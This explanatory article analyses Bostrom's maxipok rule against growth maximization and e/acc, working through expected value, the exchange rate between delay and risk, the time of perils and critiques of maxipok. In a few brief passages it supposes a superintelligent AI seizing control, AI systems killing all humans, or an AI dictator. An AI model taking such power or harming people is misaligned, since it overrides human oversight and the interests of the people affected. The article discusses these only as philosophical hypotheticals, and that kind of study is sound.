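# The maxipok rule and growth maximization: how the same vast future leads to opposite tolerance for AI risk

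## The two rules and the future they share

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed maxipok in 2002 as a rule of thumb for people who want to do good for humanity as a whole. The name is short for "maximize the probability of an OK outcome," where an OK outcome is any outcome without an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is an event that wipes out Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely, or that drastically and permanently destroys its potential for desirable development. Growth maximization is the rule of choosing whatever makes technology, output or energy use grow fastest. Economists and investors have defended versions of it, and since 2022 a movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, has been the strongest advocate of applying it to artificial intelligence.

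Defenders of both rules appeal to the value that could exist if civilization lasted for billions of years and spread through space, but they draw opposite conclusions about AI. A follower of maxipok will usually accept delaying advanced AI if the delay makes it safer, while a growth maximizer treats the delay as the main loss.

### Where the rules came from

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) listed ways humanity might die out or permanently lose its prospects, including nuclear war, engineered viruses, self-replicating nanomachines and a badly programmed superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human). Bostrom's subjective opinion was that it would be misguided to put the combined probability below 25%, and the essay offered maxipok as a way to set priorities. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimated how many lives the future could hold and how quickly delay reduces that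 number. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) gave the fullest statement of maxipok, wording the rule as "Maximize the probability of an 'OK outcome'".

Both times, Bostrom offered the rule only as a prima facie suggestion, since people have moral aims besides preventing catastrophe. It also differs from maximin, which favors the action with the best worst case. No action can bring existential risk down to zero. In Bostrom's example, a vacuum collapse that began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago might reach Earth at any moment. The worst case is therefore extinction whatever anyone does, so a consistent follower of maximin would simply enjoy the time left. Maxipok instead focuses on the probability of catastrophe, which people can change.

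The economist Tyler Cowen argued for growth maximization in his book *Stubborn Attachments*, published in October 2018. In Conversations with Tyler's *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)* (2018), Cowen said the standard is to maximize the rate of sustainable economic growth, within limits set by human rights. Growth that ends in collapse doesn't meet this standard because it isn't sustainable.

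According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, e/acc started in May 2022 with a Twitter post by the pseudonymous user Beff Jezos, whom Forbes later identified as Guillaume Verdon. The name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long championed AI safety research. That July, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) described the aim as ever larger and smarter civilizations that capture more free energy, meaning energy available to do work. The next year, the prominent venture capitalist Andreessen (2023) joined in with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which traced everything good to growth and listed "existential risk" among the slogans of a six-decade campaign against technology.

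### How large the future could be

For his most cautious total, Bostrom assumes that everyone stays on Earth, and that the planet remains habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, about an eighth of the present population. That makes 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each.

The total is far larger if humanity settles space. Under the cosmological assumptions Bostrom used in 2013, about 10^19 stars are within reach. If one star in a thousand has a planet where a billion people can live for a billion years, the reachable universe has room for 10^34 years of biological human life. If civilization instead runs minds as software on computers powered by stars, the figure becomes 10^54 years of subjective experience. Bostrom concedes that several of these inputs are debatable but argues that a few orders of magnitude either way hardly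 affect the conclusion.

The 2003 estimates are of a different kind: they give a rate of loss. Stars burn their fuel whether or not anyone uses the light, so a civilization that arrives later finds less of it left. To put a number on this, Bostrom took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies to which the Milky Way belongs, and multiplied:

1. The supercluster contains about 10^13 stars.
2. A planet-sized computer running on one star's energy could perform 10^42 operations per second.
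3. Simulating a human brain takes about 10^17 operations per second or fewer. One star could therefore run 10^25 minds at once, and the whole supercluster 10^38.
4. If each mind lives for a century, each century of delay forgoes 10^38 lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so the loss comes to roughly 10^29 potential lives per second.

A second version of the estimate counts only biological people. With 10^10 people around an average star, the supercluster would hold 10^23, and each second of delay would lose more than 10^13 potential lives. At that rate, about 15 minutes of delay loses as many potential lives as Earth alone could hold in a billion years.

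These figures are only as reliable as their assumptions. The 10^42 figure comes from a 2002 manuscript by the futurist Robert Bradbury and assumes advanced molecular nanotechnology, machinery built to atomic precision. The count of simulated people also assumes that a brain running as software has experiences, and that they matter as much as anyone else's. The count of biological people avoids both assumptions about experience, but it depends heavily on how densely people settle. In 2003 Bostrom assumed ten billion people around the average star. The 2013 assumption of a billion people around one star in a thousand gives one ten-thousandth as many people per star, and would cut the loss to about three billion lives per second.

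Three billion a second is still enormous, so Bostrom's claim that the exact figures do not matter holds after the correction. The argument also depends on assumptions that are harder to fix by recalculating. It assumes that people will eventually settle the stars and find them unoccupied. Bostrom stopped at one supercluster partly because this second assumption is harder to defend for larger regions. The argument also assumes that the lives there will be worth living and that their value adds up, so that two similar lives count for twice as much as one, whenever they occur.

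Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* calls the visions of accelerationists and effective altruists "more or less identical". For e/acc, that is nearly right about the scale of this future. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* says civilization has to leave the solar system because most free energy lies outside it, though it measures success in energy and intelligence, while Bostrom counts worthwhile lives. Andreessen pictures 50 billion people on Earth and then many more on other planets.

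Cowen doesn't fit the description well. When asked on Conversations with Tyler how many people might yet live, Cowen said the most likely case was an average of ten billion people on Earth for centuries, but not for 50,000 years. If "centuries" means five centuries, that is 5 × 10^10 lives of a hundred years each, or 1/200,000 of Bostrom's most cautious total. But Cowen was describing the most likely outcome, and an unlikely future can matter more to a decision than the most likely one.

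### Expected value and two kinds of risk

The reason is expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a clinic will certainly save 1,000 lives, while a vaccine project has a 1% chance of saving 200,000 and otherwise saves nobody. The vaccine project's expected value is 0.01 × 200,000 = 2,000 lives, twice the clinic's, even though it will very probably save nobody.

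If an astronomical number replaces the 200,000, very small probabilities begin to matter. Bostrom considers an action that lowers existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8. With 10^16 lives in the Earth-only future, that reduction is worth 10^8, or a hundred million, expected lives. Some philosophers distrust expected value at such extremes, and Bostrom acknowledges unresolved problems with tiny probabilities and infinite values.

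An existential catastrophe need not kill everyone. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives the example of a superintelligent AI that takes control and creates a nearly worthless future, but preserves *Homo sapiens* much as people preserve giant pandas. Human extinction is also not automatically an existential catastrophe, because the definition refers to Earth-originating intelligent life, which could include successors to humans. The paper mainly challenges maxipok, arguing that people can improve the far future in ways other than preventing existential catastrophes.

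For decisions about AI, the timing of the danger matters as much as its size. Background risk is the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe before anyone has deployed advanced AI, for example from nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. This risk accumulates over time. The Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change for the British government, used an extinction probability of 0.1% a year, and Bostrom points out that this amounts to 9.5% over a century. Transition risk is the one-off chance that deploying advanced AI itself causes the catastrophe. Safety research before deployment may reduce it. According to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, the distinction goes back to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which uses the term "step risk" for the one-off kind, and the philosopher Toby Ord supplied the word "transition".

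Maxipok does not inherently favour delay, because background risk accumulates during a long wait. In the 2002 essay, Bostrom thought it desirable to get superintelligence early, because it would help against other dangers and humanity would have to face its risks at some point anyway.

### Whose lives count

Everything so far has assumed the impersonal view, on which possible future people matter as much as people alive now. On the person-affecting view, what matters is how a choice affects people who exist, or who will exist whatever we choose. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that individual deaths stand out from the person-affecting perspective, while existential risk becomes central from the impersonal one.

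The clause "whatever we choose" excludes most future people, because any large policy changes when couples meet and conceive, and a child conceived a month later is a different child. Within a few generations, two different policies would produce populations with almost no one in common. People who exist under only one policy would not have been better off under the other, because they would not have existed. In practice, then, the person-affecting view is concerned almost entirely with the interests of people alive today.

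A thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes, shows the difference. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. If only existing people count, the 99% war does nearly as much harm as the war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the step from 99% to 100% was very much greater than the step from peace to 99%, because it would also prevent the rest of human history.

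By Bostrom's figures, extinction is a far greater loss on the impersonal view than on the person-affecting view. In 2003 he estimated that sudden extinction would take an average of 40 years from each of six billion people, or 2.4 × 10^11 years of life. The Earth-only future contains 10^18 years, about four million times as many. A person-affecting utilitarian would still regard extinction as a very large disaster, but would rank it alongside world poverty and disease. They would also have a reason for speed that the impersonal view lacks, because people alive now will die if life-extending technology comes too late.

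### The puzzle in the 2003 paper

*Astronomical Waste* is a founding text for maxipok, but in its first half Bostrom sincerely argues for acceleration. Anything that brings the settlement of the supercluster forward by a single second adds more than 10^29 lives, or 10^13 counting only biological lives, and few other philanthropic causes could match that. Faster technological progress brings settlement forward, and so does anything that contributes to it, including economic productivity. On its own, this half of the paper is a utilitarian case for "the greatest possible urgency of technological development" that Andreessen could have used unchanged.

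Bostrom then rejects that conclusion but keeps the numbers. He holds that even the slightest effect on whether space is ever settled outweighs an effect on when, because an existential catastrophe would prevent settlement, not just postpone it. For a standard utilitarian, reducing existential risk becomes "priority number one, two, three and four". Bostrom therefore recommends accepting delay, for years if necessary, even though he estimates that each second of it loses 10^29 lives. Whether that is consistent depends on how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth.

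## How maxipok trades years of delay against risk

Bostrom argued in 2003 that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. His one-sentence justification is that galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays people can realistically cause last for years or decades, so reducing risk matters more than avoiding delay. He leaves out the algebra, which is short and shows what the figure depends on.

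### Deriving the exchange rate

Suppose civilization will end at a fixed date T years from now, for instance because its stars burn out. Once advanced technology arrives, it produces the same value, v, every year until then. Deploying the technology today carries a probability p of existential catastrophe, after which there is no more value. The expected value of deploying today is therefore the chance of survival times the value of T good years:

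(1 − p) × vT

Now suppose people wait d years and use the time to lower the risk by an amount Δ. To be hard on delay, count the years of waiting as worth nothing. People then have a better chance of a slightly shorter future:

(1 − p + Δ) × v(T − d)

Waiting is better if the second amount is larger than the first. The v cancels, and rearranging gives:

Δ > (1 − p) × d/(T − d)

When d is tiny compared with T, the right-hand side is at most about d/T, the fraction of the future that the delay uses up. So waiting is worthwhile whenever it cuts the risk by more than about d/T.

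If the future lasts a billion years, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth ten million years. A ten-year delay loses one hundred-millionth of the future, so it is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than one in 100 million.

The cancelling of v explains how Bostrom could recommend delay while estimating that each second of it loses 10^29 lives. At that rate, which is 10^38 lives a century, a ten-year delay loses 10^37 lives. But a billion years at the same rate contains 10^45 lives, and a hundred-millionth of 10^45 is also 10^37. If only a billion people on Earth count, both sides of the comparison shrink to 10^8. The number of people in the future has no effect on the exchange rate, but the length of the future has a large one:

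| Length of the future | Cut in risk that repays a ten-year delay | Delay worth one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 500 years | 2 percentage points | 5 years |
| 1 million years | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 years |
| 1 billion years | 1 in 100 million | 10 million years |

Five hundred years is one reading of the "centuries" that Cowen thought most likely, and a million years is roughly how long a typical species lasts. Nobody knows how long the future will last, but an expected-value calculation requires only the average over the possibilities. A 1% chance of a billion years makes that average at least ten million years, so a one-percentage-point reduction in risk is worth at least 100,000 years of delay.

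### If value isn't steady

The derivation assumed that every year after deployment is worth the same. Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* drops that assumption and plots the value of each year as a curve, with the area under it representing the value of the whole future. Bringing all progress forward by a year shifts the curve to the left. If the end date stays fixed, civilization skips one year at today's level and gains one at the final level. Preventing a catastrophe saves the whole area. If the curve is a high plateau for most of its length, the comparison again reduces to d/T. In a future of a million years, one year of faster progress is then worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival.

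A delay loses more when value keeps rising, because the lost years are civilization's best. Ord suggests that the value of a civilization spreading through space in all directions might grow with the cube of time. Its total value is then proportional to T^4, and a short delay d loses about 4d/T of that total. Reducing risk by one percentage point would still make up for a delay of 2.5 million years.

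The rule fails if value grows exponentially until the end. At 2% growth a year, a one-year delay makes every later year about 2% worse, however many years there are, so one percentage point of risk is worth only six months of delay. Ord doubts that value could grow exponentially for so long. The philosopher David Thorstad shows why in *High risk, low reward*. Income per person growing at 2.1% a year from $12,000 would pass $10^100 within 110 centuries. If growth continues for a few centuries and then levels off, the exchange rate returns to roughly d/T.

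Discounting, or giving less weight to value the later it arrives, also breaks the rule. At a discount rate of 1% a year, reducing risk by one percentage point is worth one year of delay, and at 0.1% it is worth ten. Bostrom writes that his argument could accommodate some discounting. That may be true of his claim that delay wastes an enormous amount, but the ten-million-year figure holds only if the rate is close to zero. Ord defends a zero rate for value itself, arguing that people matter equally whenever they live. He also cites experiments in which people were roughly indifferent to when others received benefits.

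Delay looks better if humanity's end date depends on its own progress. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) considers a technology that inevitably causes human extinction soon after its discovery. Advancing progress by a year would bring that discovery forward, so civilization would lose a year at today's level and gain nothing at the end. A year's delay would therefore add a year without sacrificing anything in the long run. The essay leaves open whether humanity's end is more likely to come from its own progress or from something external, such as the death of the sun.

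### Galaxies slipping out of reach

Delay also reduces the number of galaxies a civilization can reach, because the expansion of space is moving distant groups of galaxies apart at an accelerating rate. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that a signal leaving Earth now could eventually reach anything within 16.5 billion light years, a region that contains about 20 billion galaxies. Each year, the radius of this region shrinks by about one light year, which puts roughly three more galaxies permanently out of reach.

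Each year of delay loses three galaxies, or thousands of stars every second, but that is only about one part in five billion of the galaxies still reachable. A delay of a million years would lose 0.02% of them, a hundred million years 2%, and a billion years 20%. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) therefore rejects a "grand strategy of haste" and argues that the relative loss is what matters.

For a future of a billion years, the lost galaxies make delay about a fifth worse, so reducing risk by one percentage point is worth a little over eight million years of delay instead of ten. But a civilization might last much longer, because the smallest stars burn for trillions of years. The time lost to a delay then becomes negligible, and the main loss is the galaxies. Counting only those, one percentage point is worth about 50 million years.

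These percentages barely depend on spacecraft speed, at least between 2% and 100% of the speed of light. A slower civilization can reach a smaller region, but that region shrinks by about the same proportion each year. The percentages do depend on the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating. Ord notes that some evidence casts doubt on the model, and that the limits would need a new analysis if it is wrong about this acceleration.

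### Why maxipok sets no ceiling on risk

We can use the exchange rate to judge whether a particular delay is worthwhile, but it doesn't imply that a 5% or 50% risk is too high to accept. To work out which risks maxipok would accept, let h be the background risk per year and p(t) the transition risk if deployment happens at time t. Assume for now that a successful deployment ends the danger permanently.

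Civilization first has to survive until t without advanced AI, which has probability e^(−ht). It then has to survive the deployment itself. The probability of an OK outcome is therefore:

P(t) = e^(−ht) × (1 − p(t))

A follower of maxipok chooses the launch date that makes P(t) as large as possible. Differentiating shows how P changes as the date moves later:

P′(t) = e^(−ht) × [−p′(t) − h(1 − p(t))]

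Here p′(t) is the rate at which the transition risk changes, which is negative while safety research is succeeding. Waiting a little longer raises P as long as the bracket is positive, and that gives the launch condition. Wait while:

−p′(t)/(1 − p(t)) > h

The left side is the proportional rate at which the chance of a safe deployment is growing. The right side is the risk per unit of time that civilization is destroyed before it deploys anything.

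Under maxipok, no value of p is too high in itself. If the transition risk is 50% and nothing anyone does will reduce it, the left side is zero, so any background risk is a reason to deploy immediately. Never deploying would be worse, because with a constant background risk the chance of surviving falls toward zero. But if the transition risk is only 1% and another year of work would halve it, waiting that year is clearly better when the background risk is 0.1% a year.

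The condition compares each moment only with the next. If safety research stalls for five years and then produces a breakthrough, P(t) will dip before it rises, and someone looking only one month ahead would deploy too early. The condition also depends on the assumption that success ends all danger. If deployed AI would not reduce the risk of nuclear war, that risk is no reason to deploy sooner. And if people can reduce background risk by other means, such as better defenses against pandemics, waiting is worthwhile even when progress on AI safety is slower.

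The cost of delay fits into the same formula. Multiplying P(t) by the years remaining, T − t, changes the launch condition to:

−p′(t)/(1 − p(t)) > h + 1/(T − t)

If the future lasts a billion years, each year of delay is therefore as bad as an extra one-in-a-billion risk of extinction. The Stern Review's extinction probability of 0.1% a year is a million times larger. On that estimate, a follower of maxipok who wants to move quickly should worry about wars and pandemics during the wait, and hardly at all about energy from stars going unused.

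Maximin treats a 1% risk of extinction the same as a 50% risk, because extinction is the worst case in both. A ban on anything that might end civilization doesn't work either, since waiting might end it too. Bostrom notes that his objection to maximin doesn't necessarily apply to the philosopher John Rawls's use of the term in welfare economics, which concerns the prospects of the worst-off class.

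### If the danger never passes

The ten-million-year figure is based on an expected lifespan of roughly a billion years for a civilization that survives the arrival of AI. Thorstad considers what follows if the expected lifespan is shorter.

His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, gives every century the same value v and the same risk of extinction r. The expected value of the future is then:

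v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If r is 20%, this comes to only four centuries' worth of value. If r is 0.1%, it is nearly a thousand.

Now suppose someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving it secures the value of this century, v, plus the expected value of all later ones, v(1 − r)/r, which together make v/r. The gain is:

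f × r × v/r = f × v

Eliminating all of this century's risk is worth exactly one century, whether that risk was 20% or 2%. The size of the risk cancels out because a more dangerous world has more risk to remove but also a shorter expected future.

Reducing a 20% risk by one percentage point removes a twentieth of it, so it justifies a delay of a twentieth of a century, or five years. That is two million times less than Bostrom's figure. Delay can still be worthwhile at this rate. Research that could reduce a 20% transition risk to 15% would justify a delay of about 25 years. But the benefit has to be large enough that people could hope to measure it.

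Even if the future grows much more valuable, reducing risk now has huge value only if later centuries are safe. Thorstad lets the value of each century grow with the cube of time, as it might for a civilization expanding through space. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth about 60 times as much as the present century if the risk is 20% per century, and 75 billion times as much if it is 0.02%.

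Thorstad therefore thinks the best way to defend both a high current risk and an astronomical value for reducing it is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level. The table shows what removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth, in centuries of present value, if the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period:

| Risk per century afterward | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
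|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

If the danger lasts for 50 centuries, humanity will almost certainly die out before it ends, so how safe the world would be afterward makes little difference. Even the best case in the table falls well short of the billion-year expected future that Bostrom's argument depends on. A billion years is ten million centuries, so an expected future that long requires the risk to fall to about one in ten million per century.

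Bostrom gives several reasons why risk might become extremely low once a civilization has developed nearly all possible technology. A disaster on one planet could not destroy a civilization with many self-sustaining colonies. Few dangerous technologies would be left to discover, and superintelligent advisers would help people foresee the remaining threats.

Thorstad isn't persuaded that space settlement would help soon enough. Settlement would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes over the next century at about one in ten thousand, compared with one in six from all causes. A few colonists on Mars would be little protection against an engineered pandemic or a hostile superintelligence. Thorstad also doubts that humanity will become wise enough, or that growing wealth will buy enough safety, for risk to fall as far as the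 hypothesis requires.

But he explicitly leaves out the possibility that AI itself will end the dangerous period, for example by putting one entity able to manage existential risks in control of civilization. This is a serious gap for a decision about when to deploy advanced AI. The launch condition rests on the assumption that a successful deployment would end the danger. Anyone who rejects that assumption has less reason to protect the distant future, but also less reason to hurry, because deployment would remove less of the background risk.

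Uncertainty about the time of perils hypothesis also favors Bostrom. The philosopher William MacAskill, commenting on Ord's framework in *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, suggests that humanity will plausibly either go extinct within the next thousand years or survive for billions. The longer future dominates the average of the two. If the constant-risk model is almost certainly right and gives an expected future of 500 years, a one-in-two-million chance that civilization will instead last a billion years adds another 500 and doubles the exchange rate. Thorstad concludes that the arguments for a time of perils are inconclusive, which is much weaker than saying that the hypothesis has less than a one-in-two-million chance of being true.

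### Tiny probabilities

That reply gives great weight to a one-in-two-million chance, which many people would take as a sign that something has gone wrong. Bostrom gives weight to a much smaller chance. He supposes only a 1% chance that the future could hold 10^52 lives, and considers an action that lowers existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point. On his inputs, the action is worth 10^30 expected lives, though he gives a lower figure, equivalent to 10^20. Either number far exceeds the eight billion people alive today.

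Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. A large enough prize can outweigh any ordinary good, however unlikely the prize. If a stranger claimed that some ritual would reduce existential risk by that amount, it would be hard to justify giving the claim a probability low enough to make the ritual worth less than saving a billion lives.

Nobody can measure a change in risk of one part in 10^20, or even tell whether an action raises or lowers the risk by that much. Bostrom suggests that saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter more through its indirect effect on existential risk than through the lives saved, and that this effect could be positive or negative. The ten-year delay has the same difficulty. It is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by one part in a hundred million, but it might also let a more reckless developer deploy first. With a threshold that low, the decision depends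 almost entirely on whether waiting raises or lowers the risk overall, which can't be inferred from the size of the future.

One remedy is to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. But the threshold would be arbitrary, and people could ignore a large danger by dividing it into small pieces. If a million separate decisions each add one part in a hundred million to the risk, a person who ignores probabilities that small could approve all of them, even though together they add about one percentage point.

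The case for caution about AI doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. Greaves and Tarsney's *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* begins the standard argument for protecting the far future with the claim that technological risks are already at "worryingly high levels". Bostrom reports that estimates of 10–20% for total existential risk this century are fairly typical, though they rest heavily on subjective judgment. If ten years of work would reduce the risk from AI from 10% to 9%, the delay is worthwhile if the expected future is longer than about a thousand years, which requires neither software minds nor space settlement.

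This reply works better for governments and AI companies than for individual donors. A government that can postpone deployment might change the risk by percentage points, while a donor's contribution might change it by one part in a billion. The reply also works only where there is good reason to think waiting will reduce the risk substantially. Bostrom's claim that even the slightest effect on the probability of survival outweighs any effect on timing still depends on multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous values.

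## What counts as an acceptable outcome

Bostrom's exchange rate between delay and risk gives every future that avoids catastrophe the same value. Maxipok likewise sorts futures into catastrophes and OK outcomes and ignores differences within each group, so its advice can depend heavily on where the line between the two groups is drawn.

Suppose a government has two ways to deploy advanced AI. One is certain to produce a mediocre but permanent world order, worth 12% of the best possible future. The other has a 95% chance of producing the best future and a 5% chance of causing extinction, so its expected value is about eight times as high. If any future worth more than 10% of the best counts as OK, a follower of maxipok will choose the mediocre order, because it is certain to be OK. If the threshold is 20%, the same person will choose the gamble.

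Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe requires a "permanent and drastic" loss of potential but sets no percentage. He explains what counts as such a loss by dividing catastrophes into four classes.

### Four classes of catastrophe

The classes depend on the idea of technological maturity, which means having capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. A mature civilization could settle space on a large scale, redesign human biology and build superintelligent minds.

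Bostrom defines human extinction as humanity dying out before it reaches technological maturity. A pandemic designed with the help of AI could cause it. But he counts as humanity any Earth-originating life that can develop language, science, technology and cumulative culture, so advanced AI would probably qualify. In that case, if AI systems killed all humans and then built their own civilization, that would not be extinction in his sense, and whether it was an existential catastrophe would depend on what they built.

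Permanent stagnation means that humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. Civilization might collapse and never recover, go through endless cycles of collapse and recovery, or level off. A permanent ban on advanced AI would probably count as leveling off, because the ability to create superintelligent minds is part of technological maturity. The ban would therefore fail maxipok even if everyone lived in peace until the sun made Earth uninhabitable. In 2003 Bostrom equated safety with the probability that people will eventually colonize the universe, so a ban that kept them on Earth forever would not count as safe.

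A mature civilization has to be able to develop and deploy technologies quickly if it wants to, but it doesn't have to use all of them. It could still count as mature if it knew how to build superintelligence and decided against it. A temporary ban is also very different from a permanent one, and Bostrom thinks a plateau is less likely to hold over longer periods.

A ban's enforcement could be more dangerous than its length. Bostrom warns that global coordination strong enough to monitor everyone indefinitely would create serious existential risks of its own, at least without adequate safeguards. A totalitarian regime might use surveillance and neurochemical manipulation to make itself impossible to overthrow. A follower of maxipok therefore has to weigh the risk from the enforcers against the risk from AI. Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in midair, which can stay in place for longer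 by burning just enough fuel to hover, but crashes when the fuel runs out.

Flawed realization means that humanity reaches maturity in a dismal way that cannot be put right, and so achieves only a small part of the value it could have. In one of Bostrom's examples, machines replace biological intelligence but lack consciousness, leaving a wealthy civilization with nobody to enjoy it. Or the machines might be conscious but much less happy than they could have been. Competition among many machine intelligences might also gradually destroy what was valuable about a good start.

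An AI that does exactly what people ask could still bring about a flawed realization. Bostrom imagines a fully reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they might choose a future that looked ideal but was dismal.

Subsequent ruination means that humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and loses them later, perhaps through an encounter with hostile extraterrestrials. Bostrom thinks people today can do nothing about this except get the starting conditions right. That is a reason to judge an AI deployment by the institutions and values it leaves in place, as well as by whether everyone survives the first few years.

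### Existential impact and trajectory impact

All four classes involve losing most of the future's value. William MacAskill and his co-author Guive Assadi object that a smaller permanent loss can also matter enormously. Their paper *Beyond Existential Risk* compares an action x with a baseline b, in which people simply waste the time or money they control. It uses four quantities:

- Px is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if people take action x.
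- Pb is the same probability under the baseline.
- Kx is the expected value of the future if people take action x and no existential catastrophe happens.
- Kb is the same expected value under the baseline.

If a future with an existential catastrophe has a value of zero, the action has an expected value of PxKx and the baseline has an expected value of PbKb. The difference between them splits into two parts:

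PxKx − PbKb = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

In the paper, an action's existential impact, (Px − Pb)Kb, is the value gained by making survival more likely. Its trajectory impact, Px(Kx − Kb), is the value gained by making the future better if civilization survives. The maxipok rule is to maximize Px, so it accounts for existential impact but not trajectory impact.

The two parts can conflict. In *Against Maxipok*, a short summary of their paper, MacAskill and Assadi imagine a world in which terrorists could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. Forming a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to 0%, but it would also lock in authoritarian control and reduce political diversity, making civilization 5% less valuable at every later time.

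Let the future without a world government be worth 100 if humanity survives. Then Pb is 0.99, Kb is 100, Px is 1 and Kx is 95:

- The existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 100 = 1.
- The trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5.
- The total is −4.

A follower of maxipok would support the world government even though it lowers the expected value of the future. Forming it would raise that value only if the permanent loss were less than 1%, or if the risk it removed were more than 5%.

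The result depends on the bioweapon threat lasting only one century. If the world faced a 1% risk every century and only a world government could remove it, the chance of surviving six centuries without that government would be 0.99^6, or about 94%. The government would be the better choice, since a guaranteed future worth 95% of the full one is better than a 94% chance of the full one. Anyone applying the example to a real proposal would need to know how long the danger will last and whether the loss of freedom is permanent.

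### The dichotomy assumption

Maxipok would still give good advice if cases like this one never arose. MacAskill and Assadi formulate the rule as the claim that, in the decisions with the highest long-term stakes, any action that is near-best overall must also be close to near-best in existential impact. For example, an action with 90% of the greatest possible overall impact might need to have at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact.

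The main assumption that would make this true is what *Beyond Existential Risk* calls dichotomy. Under this assumption, nearly all possible futures are either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and nothing people do can produce a future in between. If that is right, and futures within each group differ little in value, the only way to do much good is to make the high-value group more likely.

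In a 2013 reply to the philosopher Nick Beckstead, which the paper quotes, Bostrom acknowledged that existential risk is a more useful concept if likely scenarios "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories" than if they vary continuously.

MacAskill and Assadi consider three defenses of dichotomy.

#### Convergence on good values

Bostrom suggested that many civilizations that are good enough would move toward the best possible path over time. On this view, a civilization good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve perhaps 90%.

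MacAskill and Assadi reply that survival and power do not guarantee good values. Their example is an immortal dictator, who could be an AI or a human mind running as software. The dictator might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or might avoid good moral arguments because he doesn't want them to change his mind.

An economic version of the defense says that very rich people eventually run out of selfish uses for their money. *Beyond Existential Risk* represents such a person's preferences as U = f(x) + g(y), where x is spending on oneself and y is spending on moral goals. Each extra unit of x adds less than the one before, while each extra unit of y adds about the same amount. If U = 1,000 × ln(x) + y, another unit spent on oneself adds 1,000/x, which falls below 1, the value of a unit spent on moral goals, once x passes 1,000. Someone with 500 units would spend them all selfishly,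 but someone with a million would devote 99.9% to moral goals. People with even weak moral preferences could therefore devote most of the resources in space to moral goals.

The paper answers that selfish preferences may never be fully satisfied. A person might want to live as long as possible or collect galaxies as a hobby. Many people might each want to be the richest person alive, and that competition has no natural limit. Moral preferences can also be mistaken, and vast resources might then go into building temples to a god.

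#### An upper limit on value

The next defense is that a near-best future is easy to reach because there is a limit to how good a future can be. To many people, a world of 100 billion wonderfully happy people with plenty of freedom, little suffering and a flourishing natural world seems close to that limit. Few would give it up for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. If value levels off around this point, most futures in which humanity survives might end up near the maximum.

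The limit would have to fall within a narrow range. If it were too high, many futures would fall well short of it. If it were so low that the world is already close to it, protecting the long-term future would gain little. A limit on the total value of the universe also oddly implies that what people should do today depends on how well ancient societies or distant aliens fared.

The paper's more serious objection is that badness may have no limit even if goodness does. Ten times as many people living in utopia may not be ten times as good, but ten times as many beings in agony does seem about ten times as bad. If so, bad futures could still vary enormously in how bad they are, and making one less bad could be extremely valuable.

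If goodness has a limit but badness doesn't, survival could even be undesirable. About 10^22 star systems are within reach. If a utopia in one of them is already close to the best possible outcome, filling all of them with suffering would be more than 10^22 times as bad as the utopia is good. Even a tiny probability of that outcome would then give humanity's survival a negative expected value. This is a strong reason not to defend maxipok with a limit on goodness alone, but someone who thinks badness also has a limit could avoid the conclusion.

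#### A few uses of resources that are far better than the rest

The last defense is that the best use of matter and energy might produce thousands of times more value than almost any other likely use. This defense doesn't require convergence or a limit on value. The paper calls the hypothetical best product "valorium". If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be whatever kind of computer generates the most pleasure per unit of energy. A civilization would either produce it and have an enormously valuable future, or produce something else and achieve almost nothing by comparison.

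The evidence is mixed on whether some human experiences are far more intense than others. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight rise roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and there is some evidence that pleasant feelings do too, which would make extreme differences in intensity less likely.

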